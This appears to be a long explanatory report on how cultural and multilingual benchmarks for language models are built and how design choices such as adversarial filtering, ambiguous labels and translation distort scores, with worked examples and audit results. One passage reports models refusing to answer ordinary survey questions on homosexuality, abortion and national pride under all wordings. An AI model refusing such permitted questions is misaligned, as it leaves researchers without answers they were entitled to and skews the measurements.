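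IndQA's majority rule reduces the effect. If three models with 60% accuracy and independent errors are used as the filter, at least two will fail about 352 of the 1,000 questions. Each filter model would score 27% on those questions, because it sometimes passed when the other two failed, while a fourth model with the same accuracy and independent errors would score 60%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this on the much smaller language models of the time. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter four English datasets. Filtering with stronger models generally lowered all the models' scores, but all except the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when the filter used their own base model. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

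In a recent study of larger models, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took a Ukrainian examination for judges and removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the four options alone, with the question hidden. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question, less than it would get by guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Some of that gap must reflect GPT-5.6's greater ability rather than filter bias. After Ovcharov corrected for habits such as favouring option A, 14 of the 18 models not used for filtering scored within about three points of chance, so the filter worked against most models but not the strongest.

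### The launch scores and OpenAI's two caveats

The Indian education site Adda247 lists the results at launch in Adda247's *IndQA*:

| | Maker | Score | Used in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 34.9% | For part of the set |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 34.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 29.7% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 28.5% | No |
| o3 | OpenAI | 28.1% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 20.3% | Yes |
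| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 12.1% | No |

GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is 0.6 points, and each score has a margin of error of up to two points. OpenAI warns that its filter confounds GPT-5's relative performance and could disadvantage all OpenAI models compared with other companies'. GPT-5 may therefore have been well ahead of Gemini on the experts' full set of questions before filtering, but the size of that lead can't be calculated from the published scores.

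OpenAI could estimate the size of the bias because it added GPT-5 to the filter late, after some questions had already been selected. If the filter biases scores, GPT-5 should do worse relative to Gemini on the questions selected using GPT-5 than on the others, provided that the two groups are otherwise similar.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checked for a related bias. Its filter kept harmful requests that at least two of five model families had refused, which could favour those families. The check compared 15 models from the five families with three from outside. Two of the families had higher scores, but both are also known for strong safety training, so the comparison couldn't separate the filter's effect from the models' own caution. Also scoring every model on the requests the filter removed would separate the two better.

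OpenAI's method puts its own models at a disadvantage, but using a model to write a test can instead raise that model's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the questions for *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge about India, and then got the highest score. It may have been the best model tested, or it may have written questions it could already answer.

The second caveat is that scores are hard to compare across languages. GPT-5 scored about 45% in Hindi and 44% in Hinglish, and did worst in Bengali and Telugu. OpenAI says these figures are not a comparison of language ability, because each language has different questions. The filter also distorts the comparison. If the filtering models correctly answer 80% of the Hindi drafts and 40% of the Odia ones, OpenAI will keep only the hardest fifth of the Hindi questions but 60% of the Odia questions, which will be a more ordinary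 sample. This narrows the gap in scores between the two languages, so a benchmark built this way is poorly suited to finding the languages in which a model performs worst.

### What a rising score would show

OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track improvement within a family of models. It promised results for later models but does not seem to have published any. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found that developers of Indian models report their scores on various other tests, such as BharatBench and SANSKRITI. The launch figures are now a year old, and newer models have replaced all seven in the table.

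The score of OpenAI's models nearly tripled between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5, so the newer model clearly answers some questions that the older one couldn't, but the size of the rise is less informative. Model A, in the earlier example, passed 600 questions and failed the 400 that its builder kept. If its successor passes 100 of those 400 and still passes all of the 600, its accuracy on all 1,000 rises from 60% to 70%, but its score on the filtered set rises from zero to 25%. If the successor also fails 100 of the 600, its overall accuracy stays at 60%. Its filtered score still rises to 25%, because the questions it newly fails are not in the test.

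Luck can raise the score even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose A always gets 400 of the 1,000 questions right, always gets 200 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 400. It will fail about 400 on the first attempt, half of them through bad luck. If it retries those 400, it will score about 25%. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the opposite effect on leaderboards, where the top model owes its position partly to good luck. OpenAI could avoid most of this increase by rerunning each filtering model and using the new score as the baseline, but that can't show whether a successor now fails questions the earlier model got right.

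Comparing two versions of Gemini would be somewhat safer, since neither was used to select the questions, but the difference in their scores still wouldn't measure how much better one is at ordinary questions about India.

Rediff's *OpenAI Trains ChatGPT To 'Think in Indian'* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Srinivas Narayanan as saying that the company wants curated datasets to help its models understand cultural and historical nuances. If OpenAI trains a model on similar material from experts, a higher IndQA score may show that the model has learned what such experts consider important. The score would be weaker evidence that the model has improved on customs the experts weren't asked about.

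### Whose India the experts know

OpenAI's examples of its experts include a Telugu actor and screenwriter with more than 750 films, an international chess grandmaster, an award-winning Punjabi composer, a Kannada dictionary editor and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. These experts know a great deal about the refined and specialist parts of Indian culture. They presumably also know their own families' habits, but they have no special authority on what, say, a bus conductor's family eats on a weekday.

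OpenAI also required the experts to have native-level English. It says in the same announcement that about a billion Indians don't use English as their primary language, so the experts come from an unusually educated part of the population. The list includes ten Indian languages but omits 12 of the country's 22 official ones, including Urdu and Assamese. And since INDICA found that customs vary by region, an expert on Bengal's heritage may not represent other parts of the East well.

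The filter then increases the share of specialist questions. If 500 drafts concern everyday life and 500 concern specialist subjects, and the filtering model correctly answers 80% of the everyday questions and 40% of the specialist ones, it fails 100 everyday questions and 300 specialist ones. Specialist subjects therefore go from half of the drafts to three quarters of the benchmark. The weights in the first section's weighted-score formula now depend on the model's weaknesses. The everyday questions that survive are also likely to be about unusual customs, because models' training data describes common ones many times.

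Most Indians would probably fail many of these questions, but OpenAI reports no score for ordinary Indians. Goodenough's definition of culture would also leave out much specialist knowledge, since few people need to know how to date a temple to behave acceptably. A low score on IndQA therefore doesn't show that a model would give a visitor bad advice about manners. *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?*, an IBM article by Sivaram, presents the benchmark as a guide to whether a system is ready for business use in India. For a shop's chatbot, a random sample of customers' questions would be a much better guide.

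Questions with errors in the answer key are also more likely to survive the filter than good questions. If 30 of 1,000 drafts have a faulty rubric that every model fails, and the filtering model fails 40% of the other 970, the benchmark will keep 418 questions, and the share of faulty ones will rise from 3% to 7%. Questions on which people disagree may accumulate in the same way. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models kept more of the examples on which annotators had disagreed. In a cultural benchmark, such a question may have a good answer that differs from the expert's. CulturalBench's majority filter removes contested customs, while OpenAI's filter may concentrate them in IndQA, where answers are graded by one expert's criteria.

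### What expert authors and hard questions are good for

Experts are much less likely than casual annotators to write a faulty rubric. A vote among five people recruited online can establish how to reserve a seat, but not a point of Kannada grammar or the history of a temple. OpenAI also had other experts review and correct each question until they approved it, which should catch some of the errors that the filter would otherwise favour. Classical music and temple architecture are as much a part of Indian culture as what people eat for breakfast, and a student writing an essay on them needs accurate answers.

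There is also a strong case for using difficult questions. OpenAI built IndQA partly because the best models had bunched together near the top of older multilingual tests. In *Hindi Language*, a ranking by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, the top five models score between 91 and 94 points for general reasoning in Hindi, which is too close together to guide a developer or a buyer. GPT-5 scores 91 there, twice its percentage on IndQA's Hindi questions.

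Harder tests can also show differences between models that easier ones don't show. Agarwal and Jain report that Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 90.6% on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test on which leading developers no longer report results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it scored 11.2%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%.

The filter doesn't have to use only one company's models. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a varied group of models, which should spread the disadvantage more evenly, although they expect the contested examples to remain. OpenAI could also keep a random sample of the questions its models passed and score it separately. That would preserve more questions about everyday customs and show whether a new model fails any that earlier models passed.

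## How common these faults are, and what audits of published benchmarks found

At least five teams have reviewed the literature on culture and language models, and together their reviews suggest that such faults are common. But the reviews' counts of design faults don't measure the effect on a model's score, which a fault may change by 30 points or not at all.

### Five reviews of the field

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined "culture". Each tested models on a dataset used as a proxy for some aspect of culture.

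Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. These included covering only a few cultures (40% of papers), using categories too coarse to capture differences within a group (28%), and using data that stayed fixed while culture changes (12%). Nationality was the proxy for culture in 36% of the papers.

These percentages include only faults that benchmark builders admit, so they probably understate how common the faults are. A fixed list of questions is static whether or not its builders mention it, so the true share for static content must be far above 12%. The method also makes candid researchers' benchmarks look worse. INDICA acknowledges that its data hide differences within each region, while TaarofBench doesn't acknowledge this about Iranians, so a count of this kind would record the fault only for INDICA.

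AlKhamissi and colleagues judged the faults themselves. They hand-picked 20 benchmarks, although their table has 21 rows, and ticked which of six faults each one had:

| Fault | Benchmarks with a tick, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Material that reflects mostly Western, urban internet users | at least 19 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Survey scales or yes-no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 |
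| A country stands for a culture | 6 |
| The majority's answer counts as everyone's | 6 |
| Questions lack social and historical context | 4 |

These counts are rough. The methods section gives no rule for marking a fault and no measure of agreement between coders. CulturalBench is not marked as assuming consensus, even though it uses a majority filter. NormAd is not marked as treating countries as cultures, even though it covers etiquette in 75 countries. AlKhamissi and colleagues present the study as qualitative and argue for reading a few benchmarks closely rather than aiming for statistical coverage. They also left out several datasets that they credit with real progress, such as PRISM, which makes the faults look more common than they are.

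*Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, classifying 102 of 105 benchmarks (97.1%) as "majority-focused". These benchmarks align models with the prevailing view in a group, while "diversity-aware" ones also take account of differences within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes the risk that a model may reproduce a country's supposed dominant norm and overlook substantial disagreement there.

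The harm from focusing on a group's majority depends on how divided the group is, and the 97.1% figure doesn't distinguish benchmarks about nearly universal customs from those about contested ones.

The largest review, *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 375 papers, 320 of which present datasets. It found that dataset builders draw on social-science research less than on other sources and rely more on coarse proxies. It still calls the existing datasets a "robust foundation" for measuring abilities such as cultural knowledge, and recommends that researchers now focus on improving models' performance on them. That advice is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' figure, because training a model to do well on majority-focused benchmarks tends to teach it to leave minorities out.

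The five reviews' samples partly overlap. CulturalBench, for example, appears in both AlKhamissi and colleagues' table and CULTUREMINE. However, more than half of CULTUREMINE's papers date from 2025, after Zhou and colleagues' sample ends. Because of the overlap, the five high counts are weaker evidence than they would be if the samples were separate. The counts also don't show how much a fault changes a score. Measuring that requires changing the benchmark and running the models again.

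### NormAd's stories about manners

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) did this for NormAd-ETI, a set of 2,615 short stories about everyday etiquette in 75 countries. Abhinav Rao and colleagues built NormAd to test whether models can adapt their judgements of manners as the prompt includes less information about the culture.

In one story, Alice confirms the time of a visit in the United Kingdom but arrives ten minutes late. The model has to say whether this is socially acceptable, and can answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". It gets the question three times, with different information:

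1. A specific rule, here to plan ahead and arrive within the agreed time.
2. The country and an abstract value, here respect for the host's time.
3. The country alone.

The gold answer is "Yes" for 943 stories, "No" for 875 (including Alice's) and "Neutral" for 797. A model gets a Neutral item right by answering "Neither".

Singh and colleagues tested five small open models and two larger commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models averaged 78.4% accuracy when given the rule, 61.2% when given the country and value, and 54.6% when given only the country. This could mean that models can apply a rule of etiquette but don't know many countries' rules.

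### What "Neutral" meant

In NormAd, the label "Neutral" means that the rule shown with a story has nothing to do with the story. The builders made these items by pairing a story with a rule from a different cultural cluster, a group of countries with similar values. A reader would probably misread "Neutral" as meaning that an action is neither polite nor rude, or that people in the country disagree about it.

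For example, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule says to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes. When the prompt includes the rule, "Neither" is a sensible answer, because the story doesn't mention Maria's clothes, and GPT-5.6 gave that answer. In the third condition, however, the prompt contains only the story and the word "Peru". The builders wrote the story for Austria and introduced Peru when they constructed the Neutral item. The gold answer is still "Neutral", although the prompt no longer includes the rule that made it so. An expert on Peruvian manners who answered "Yes" would be marked wrong.

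With only the country as a clue, the models answered an average of 4.8% of the Neutral items correctly. The last column below excludes the Neutral items and is calculated from the accuracies Singh and colleagues report for each label.

| | Rule shown | Country only | Country only, Neutral items | Country only, without Neutral items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 65.3% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
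| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.6% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 89.5% | 55.9% | 1.0% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 55.7% | 3.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.4% | 55.5% | 12.5% | 74.3% |
| Gemma-4B | 80.2% | 49.5% | 4.6% | 69.2% |
| Ministral-3B | 65.9% | 43.5% | 12.0% | 57.3% |

Removing the Neutral items raises every score by 14 to 29 points. Gemini goes from about two thirds correct to 94%, so a developer who read only the published type of score would badly underrate it. The ranking of the seven models doesn't change. The ranking in GYROval also stayed largely the same when the make-up of the test changed. But the gaps between the seven models grow, and Gemini's lead over Qwen3.5-4B doubles from 10 points to 20.

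The conclusion about countries' rules is also weaker, but part of it holds. Average accuracy was about 24 points lower in the country-only condition than in the rule condition. Roughly 13 of those points come from the Neutral items, and the other 11 come from stories that the models had a fair chance of judging. The models' main mistake was accepting bad manners. Their accuracy on the "No" stories fell from 92% to 66%. In the 22 stories where somebody breaks a Latin American custom about gifts, Gemma-4B accepted every violation and Gemini accepted one.

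### Repairing the question

The prompt offers "Neither" without explaining it, so Singh and colleagues tried several explanations. Telling the models to choose it if the rule doesn't apply raised accuracy on Neutral items from 47% to 80% when the models could see the rule. But the models then chose it too often, and their accuracy on the other items fell from 92% to 79%. Overall accuracy rose by only about one point, so that figure alone doesn't reveal either change.

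Defining all three options, with one extra sentence each, worked much better. Accuracy rose to 73% on Neutral items and stayed at 93% on the rest, which raised the overall average from 78% to about 87%. That gain of about nine points is larger than many of the gaps between models on cultural benchmarks. When the prompt showed only the country, the same definitions left the overall average at about 55%, because they don't supply the missing rule.

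Some of the gain came from explicitly allowing the models to answer "Neither", not from the definitions. Singh and colleagues also tried a clause that simply allowed this answer when the situation was neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable, and it raised accuracy on Neutral items to 66%.

Singh and colleagues recommend asking two separate questions: does the rule bear on the action, and does the action follow it? They score each with Youden's J,

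J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity is the share of one class that a model identifies correctly, and specificity the same share for the other class. Guessing gives 0 and perfect judgement gives 1. Between the rule condition and the country-only condition, average J fell from 0.63 to 0.05 for whether the rule applies, and from 0.88 to 0.53 for whether the action conforms.

The 0.05 is very weak evidence about the models. In the country-only version, the first question becomes whether the named country's norms are relevant to the action. Peruvian norms are surely relevant to how a guest greets a host, but according to the answer key they aren't. Singh and colleagues themselves conclude that the prompt doesn't give enough information to settle the question.

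Splitting the question also fails with weak models. When shown the rule, the five small models called it irrelevant 38 percentage points more often for actions that broke it than for actions that followed it, although the rule applied equally to both. GPT-5.6 and Gemini showed almost no gap.

The audit covers a single benchmark, and nobody has measured how well people do when only the country is named. Singh and colleagues didn't ask people to relabel the stories, so the "Yes" and "No" answers may also contain errors. Even so, their study measures the effect of a fault, which the five reviews don't do. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave NormAd four ticks, none of which concerns the meaning of "Neutral".

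### Questionnaires and answer formats

Some cultural tests have no gold answers. Researchers give a model a questionnaire that people in many countries have answered, and see which country's answers are closest to the model's. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this with five OpenAI models and found that all of them gave answers resembling those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Prompting the newer models to answer for a particular country brought their answers closer to those of its people for 71–81% of countries and territories.

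A result like this assumes that a model's answers are fairly stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models of the time. They took 180 survey questions with answers from 15 countries, reversed the order of the options, and separately switched between asking for an option's number and asking for its text. Neither change alters a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

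The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the models' answers vary. The questions had four options, so neighbouring options are 0.333 apart, and a model that moved one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions would shift its average answer by 0.114. National averages differ so little that even modest changes in a single respondent's answers are large by comparison. But a test that tries to place a model among countries relies on those small differences.

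Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models don't state. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models to rate the applicants. They then varied whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone, how many points the scale had, which role the model played, and whether it had to give reasons. They tested each change on six cultural dimensions and found a significant effect at the 5% level in 14 of the 24 tests. The effects varied widely in size. Asking for reasons had an effect of 0.770 on the preference between long-term and short-term thinking, on ratings that run at most from −1 to 1, but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy. The models' cultural preferences were therefore not all arbitrary, but a researcher who tried only one format could not have known which would hold.

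The option to stay neutral mattered as much here as in NormAd. Mazeika and colleagues had made models choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that GPT-4o valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when it answered on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose "no preference" every time. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o had no leaning, since it may have learned to give neutral answers as the safe option.

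Asking a model to speak for a country doesn't reliably make its answers match those of people there, either. Khan and colleagues found that models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports that role-playing instructions brought commercial models closer to people on one standard questionnaire, but not consistently in open-ended situations. A general instruction to adopt a culture also moved models closer to some subgroups than to others, and the favoured subgroups varied between communities, so a better questionnaire score may come from imitating one part of a population.

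### Noise, tone and refusals on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' test with 12 models. The test uses ten survey questions to place each model on a map of 88 countries. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, the other from traditional to secular values. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

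ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 wordings of the instructions, and σ_models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and its highest value was 5.56.

This test is strict, partly because it adds the two kinds of noise, which gives a higher total than the usual formula for independent errors. It also defines the signal as the difference between models, not between human cultures. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, the signal would be tiny and the ratio large, even if every model were far from Jordan or Nigeria. A ratio above 1 means that a single answer can't reliably tell one model from another. It doesn't rule out a Western lean, and all ten models that could be placed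 on the map fell in its self-expressive half. GPT-4o landed less than half a unit from Tao and colleagues' position.

Averaging over many wordings would remove much of the random noise, but not the effect of tone, which pushed the models in a consistent direction on average. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote their instructions in standard, friendly and combative styles. Changing the style moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. A study that uses one style could report a precise position for Mistral-7B that would not hold under a different style.

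Two models could not be placed on the map, which requires an answer to every question. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the one on national pride. Such refusals act like a filter on the items and tend to remove the questions on which cultures differ most. Dropping those questions to keep the two models in the study could make the models look more alike than they are.

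Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. To get an answer from AceGPT, Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is. The median noise-to-signal ratio for that question was 1.45 with their wording and 0.95 with the survey's wording. They asked everything in English, so it is unknown whether AceGPT would have answered in Arabic, or where its answers would have placed it.

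## Multilingual alternatives: Global MMLU, INCLUDE and Global PIQA

A test in English can't show how well a model serves people who write to it in Arabic or Amharic. The cheapest remedy is to translate an existing test, and researchers have often done this with MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. Its compilers used English-language sources, and several subjects, such as American history and law, concern only the United States. The questions on moral scenarios require a judgement by American moral standards, even when they are translated into Swahili. A developer may still report the result simply as the model's score in Swahili.

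### How much of MMLU depends on a culture

To measure this for *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 paid and volunteer annotators read 2,850 of the questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. At least three people read each question, and a mark counted if half or more of them applied it.

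The study calls questions with at least one mark culturally sensitive, and 792 questions (28%) met that definition. Of the questions that required knowledge of a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, 4% South Asian culture and 1.1% African culture. Of the Western culture questions, 73.9% concerned the United States. Of the questions that required knowledge of a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe.

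Singh, Romanou and colleagues also write that 28% of questions require knowledge of Western cultures, but that figure includes questions about any culture, region or dialect. In their breakdown, about 11% of the sample concerns Western culture and about 12% concerns North America, with some overlap. A question about Buddhism also counts as culturally sensitive, so the label doesn't mean that a question is about America.

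The full dataset contains all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions in 42 languages, including English. The quality of the translations varies:

- Paid professionals corrected machine translations into Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish.
- Ten languages, including Korean and Yoruba, use professional translations that OpenAI had already released.
- Volunteers corrected some of the questions in 11 languages, including Amharic and Persian.
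- The other 16, including Hausa, Greek and Somali, have only machine translations.

A language needed only 50 human-translated questions, less than half a percent of the test, to join the volunteer group. Reviewers changed 36.9% of the questions they checked, so the unchecked ones probably contain many awkward or wrong translations.

Poor translations can raise scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine-translated Yoruba than on human-translated Yoruba, perhaps because much of the Yoruba in their training data was machine-translated. A machine-translated test may therefore overstate how well a model understands Yoruba as people write it.

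### Rankings on sensitive and neutral questions

Singh, Romanou and colleagues ranked 14 models from 2024 on the whole sample, then separately on its 792 sensitive and 2,058 neutral questions. On average across languages, 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones.

In French, two models changed rank on the neutral questions, by one place each, while eight changed rank on the sensitive ones. Command R and Aya Expanse 32B, both from Cohere, the Canadian company whose research lab led the study, rose two places each, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B fell three. The sensitive questions are mostly about America, so a model that does well on them has shown that it knows American matters when asked in French. It may know no more than its rivals about French customs, so the sensitive ranking may not be the better guide for a developer with users in France.

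Part of the extra movement in the rankings comes from the sizes of the two sets. The neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is unlikely to differ much from the ranking on the full sample. The sensitive set is also noisier, with a margin of error of 3.4 points at scores near 60%, compared with 2.1 for the neutral set. Ranking the models on random draws of 792 questions, the size of the sensitive set, would show how much movement to expect from size alone.

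The two sets also cover different subjects:

| | Share of sensitive questions | Share of neutral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 55.8% | 10.1% |
| Social sciences | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.9% | 45.0% |
| Medicine | 2.4% | 16.1% |
| Business | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Other | 8.1% | 1.8% |

A model that is strong in history and weak in mathematics will rank higher on the sensitive set, whatever it knows about any culture. The mix of subjects also affects scores and can make cultural questions look easier than they are. The large open models averaged 66.8% on the sensitive questions and 61.6% on the neutral ones. But Singh, Romanou and colleagues also made a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language and more closely matched subjects, and on that version models did worse on the sensitive questions.

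### Does a hard question stay hard in translation?

Comparing scores across translations assumes that a question is about equally hard in each language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this with about 100 models on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. In the simplest version of their method, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

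P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. They estimated the difficulties separately in each language and compared the order of the questions from easiest to hardest. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order in both languages, and 0 would mean no relation.

The average correlation in question difficulty between languages was 0.52. Correlations were higher among European languages, at 0.60 to 0.67, and lowest for Swahili. Difficulty was more consistent across languages for science and medicine (0.59) than for other subjects (0.49). Cultural content may explain some of that gap, but it can't be the main reason difficulty shifts between languages, because a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages had an average correlation of only 0.50. Much of the shift probably comes from the translations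 or from the models' weaker ability in some languages.

Dhar and colleagues traced the instability to particular questions rather than whole languages, so builders could find those questions and repair or drop them. They also estimated how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, and found that this hardly carried over between languages, with a correlation of about 0.10. A team that shortens a benchmark by keeping the English questions that best separate models can't assume the same questions will work as well in Japanese. All the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones with better Swahili might show more agreement between languages.

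Even a perfect translation would leave the subject matter unchanged. *DaKultur*, a 2025 study of Danish by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, found automatically translated data inadequate for evaluating cultural awareness, according to Bagheri Nezhad's *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026). Data from native speakers made people more willing to accept models' answers and made automatic evaluation more useful. Danish is well resourced by world standards, so better translation software alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

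### INCLUDE: exams that already existed

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) avoids translation by using exam questions originally written in each language. Its 197,243 questions cover 44 languages and come from 52 countries. They are drawn from school and university exams, professional certifications, and licensing tests, such as driving tests. Native speakers checked that software had extracted the questions correctly. About 40% of the questions came from other researchers' published benchmarks.

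Only 16.4% of the questions come from exams labelled as cultural, while 34.4% come from subjects such as mathematics, where the region doesn't matter. These labels apply to whole exams rather than individual questions.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, expanded the collection to more than 220,000 questions, 91 languages and 86 countries. Contributors chose between co-authorship and payment, which started at $0.50 per question. This time OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted each question into one of four types:

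1. Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in formal logic.
2. Region-conditional questions have different answers in different places, as with speed limits.
3. Region-anchored questions concern well-documented facts about a place, such as a major war.
4. Region-embedded questions concern knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices.

These are scores for four of the models, in the original languages except for the last column:

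| | Agnostic | Conditional | Anchored | Embedded | All types | All types, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 79.7% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% | 77.5% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 67.3% | 64.7% |

The best score is almost the same as GPT-4o's on the 2024 version, which was 76–79% depending on the prompt. But the new average includes 47 more languages, many with little text on the web, so models may still have improved over those two years.

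Every model scored lower on embedded questions, which are the closest to custom, than on anchored ones, and the average drop among commercial models was 14.5 points. Some of this drop may come from how the questions were sorted. GPT-5.5 had to judge whether English sources document a fact well, and a model may label a fact obscure because it can't recall it, which would put questions that models often get wrong into the embedded group. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.5's labels matched those of two human annotators 79.5% of the time on average.

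English scores may also understate what the models know. Gemini scored 75.2% on embedded questions in the original languages but 63.3% in English translation. As with taarof, the local language may help a model recall local knowledge. But poor translations of local terms would also lower the English scores, and GPT-5.5 produced the translations without a full human check.

The scores also give reason to suspect some answer keys. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues looked for regional questions on which 23 models together did no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of the anchored and embedded questions overall, 34.2% of Ghana's and 30.0% of Nigeria's. The researchers take such questions as a sign of missing knowledge, but a model that knows nothing should still guess right about a quarter of the time. The models scored significantly below that on roughly half of these Ghanaian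 and Nigerian questions, so they must have tended towards the same wrong answers, either because they share a misconception or because the key is wrong.

The Galician results are also puzzling. Gemini had the highest score, but it was only 31.7%, compared with 90.3% in Dutch, even though Galician and Portuguese speakers can understand much of each other's speech. Faulty questions seem a more likely cause than poor ability in the language.

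### The official answer

Even a correct answer key records what a ministry, school board or licensing body accepts. That suits a learner driver, but it's a narrow view of a culture. If two neighbouring countries teach opposite accounts of who started a war between them, a model gets full marks by giving each government's account in that country's exam. A model that gives the account most historians favour in both exams loses a point in one of them. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues acknowledge that some questions involve disputed events and religious or political positions, and that a single answer can present one authority's view as fact. They ask readers to treat a correct answer as matching a stated regional context, not as being true.

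Exams also leave out much of daily life. The largest subjects in INCLUDE-2.0 are language, with 28,000 questions, and history, with 20,936. National exams seldom cover what a family gives a new mother or the customs of groups left out of the curriculum. Diversity within a culture is especially hard to find in exam questions, because national exams are designed to hold every pupil to the same answers.

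### Global PIQA: 100 questions from each group of speakers

*Global PIQA* (2025) tests more everyday knowledge. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote its questions, mostly in languages they speak. They modelled it on PIQA, an English test of common sense about physical objects, and broadened it to include local food, customs and folklore. Each question has one right and one wrong solution, and the guidelines were to write questions whose answers an average native speaker would probably know.

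Of the 146 groups of contributors, 128 drafted their questions entirely by hand. One group spent a month adapting sentences that family and friends had said. Another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that the wording sounded natural. Groups that tried drafting with language models discarded most of the drafts, and the two that reported figures kept 14.6% and 22.0%.

The organisers selected 100 questions for each of 136 language varieties. A second part has 103 questions about objects, space and time. The organisers wrote these in English, and native speakers checked the translations into 131 varieties. Together the two parts cover 141 varieties. Even plain questions like these were sometimes hard to translate. At least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve", so a question about sugar did not work in them. Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has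 no words for north, south, east and west, so its version omits two more questions.

The strongest commercial models averaged over 90% on both parts in the 2026 revision, which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among others. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the test, scored 84.9% on the native questions and 82.4% on the translated ones. The averages hide some very weak languages. These are the best scores that any model achieved:

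| | Translated questions (guessing gives 25%) | Native questions (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
| Burushaski | – | 59% |

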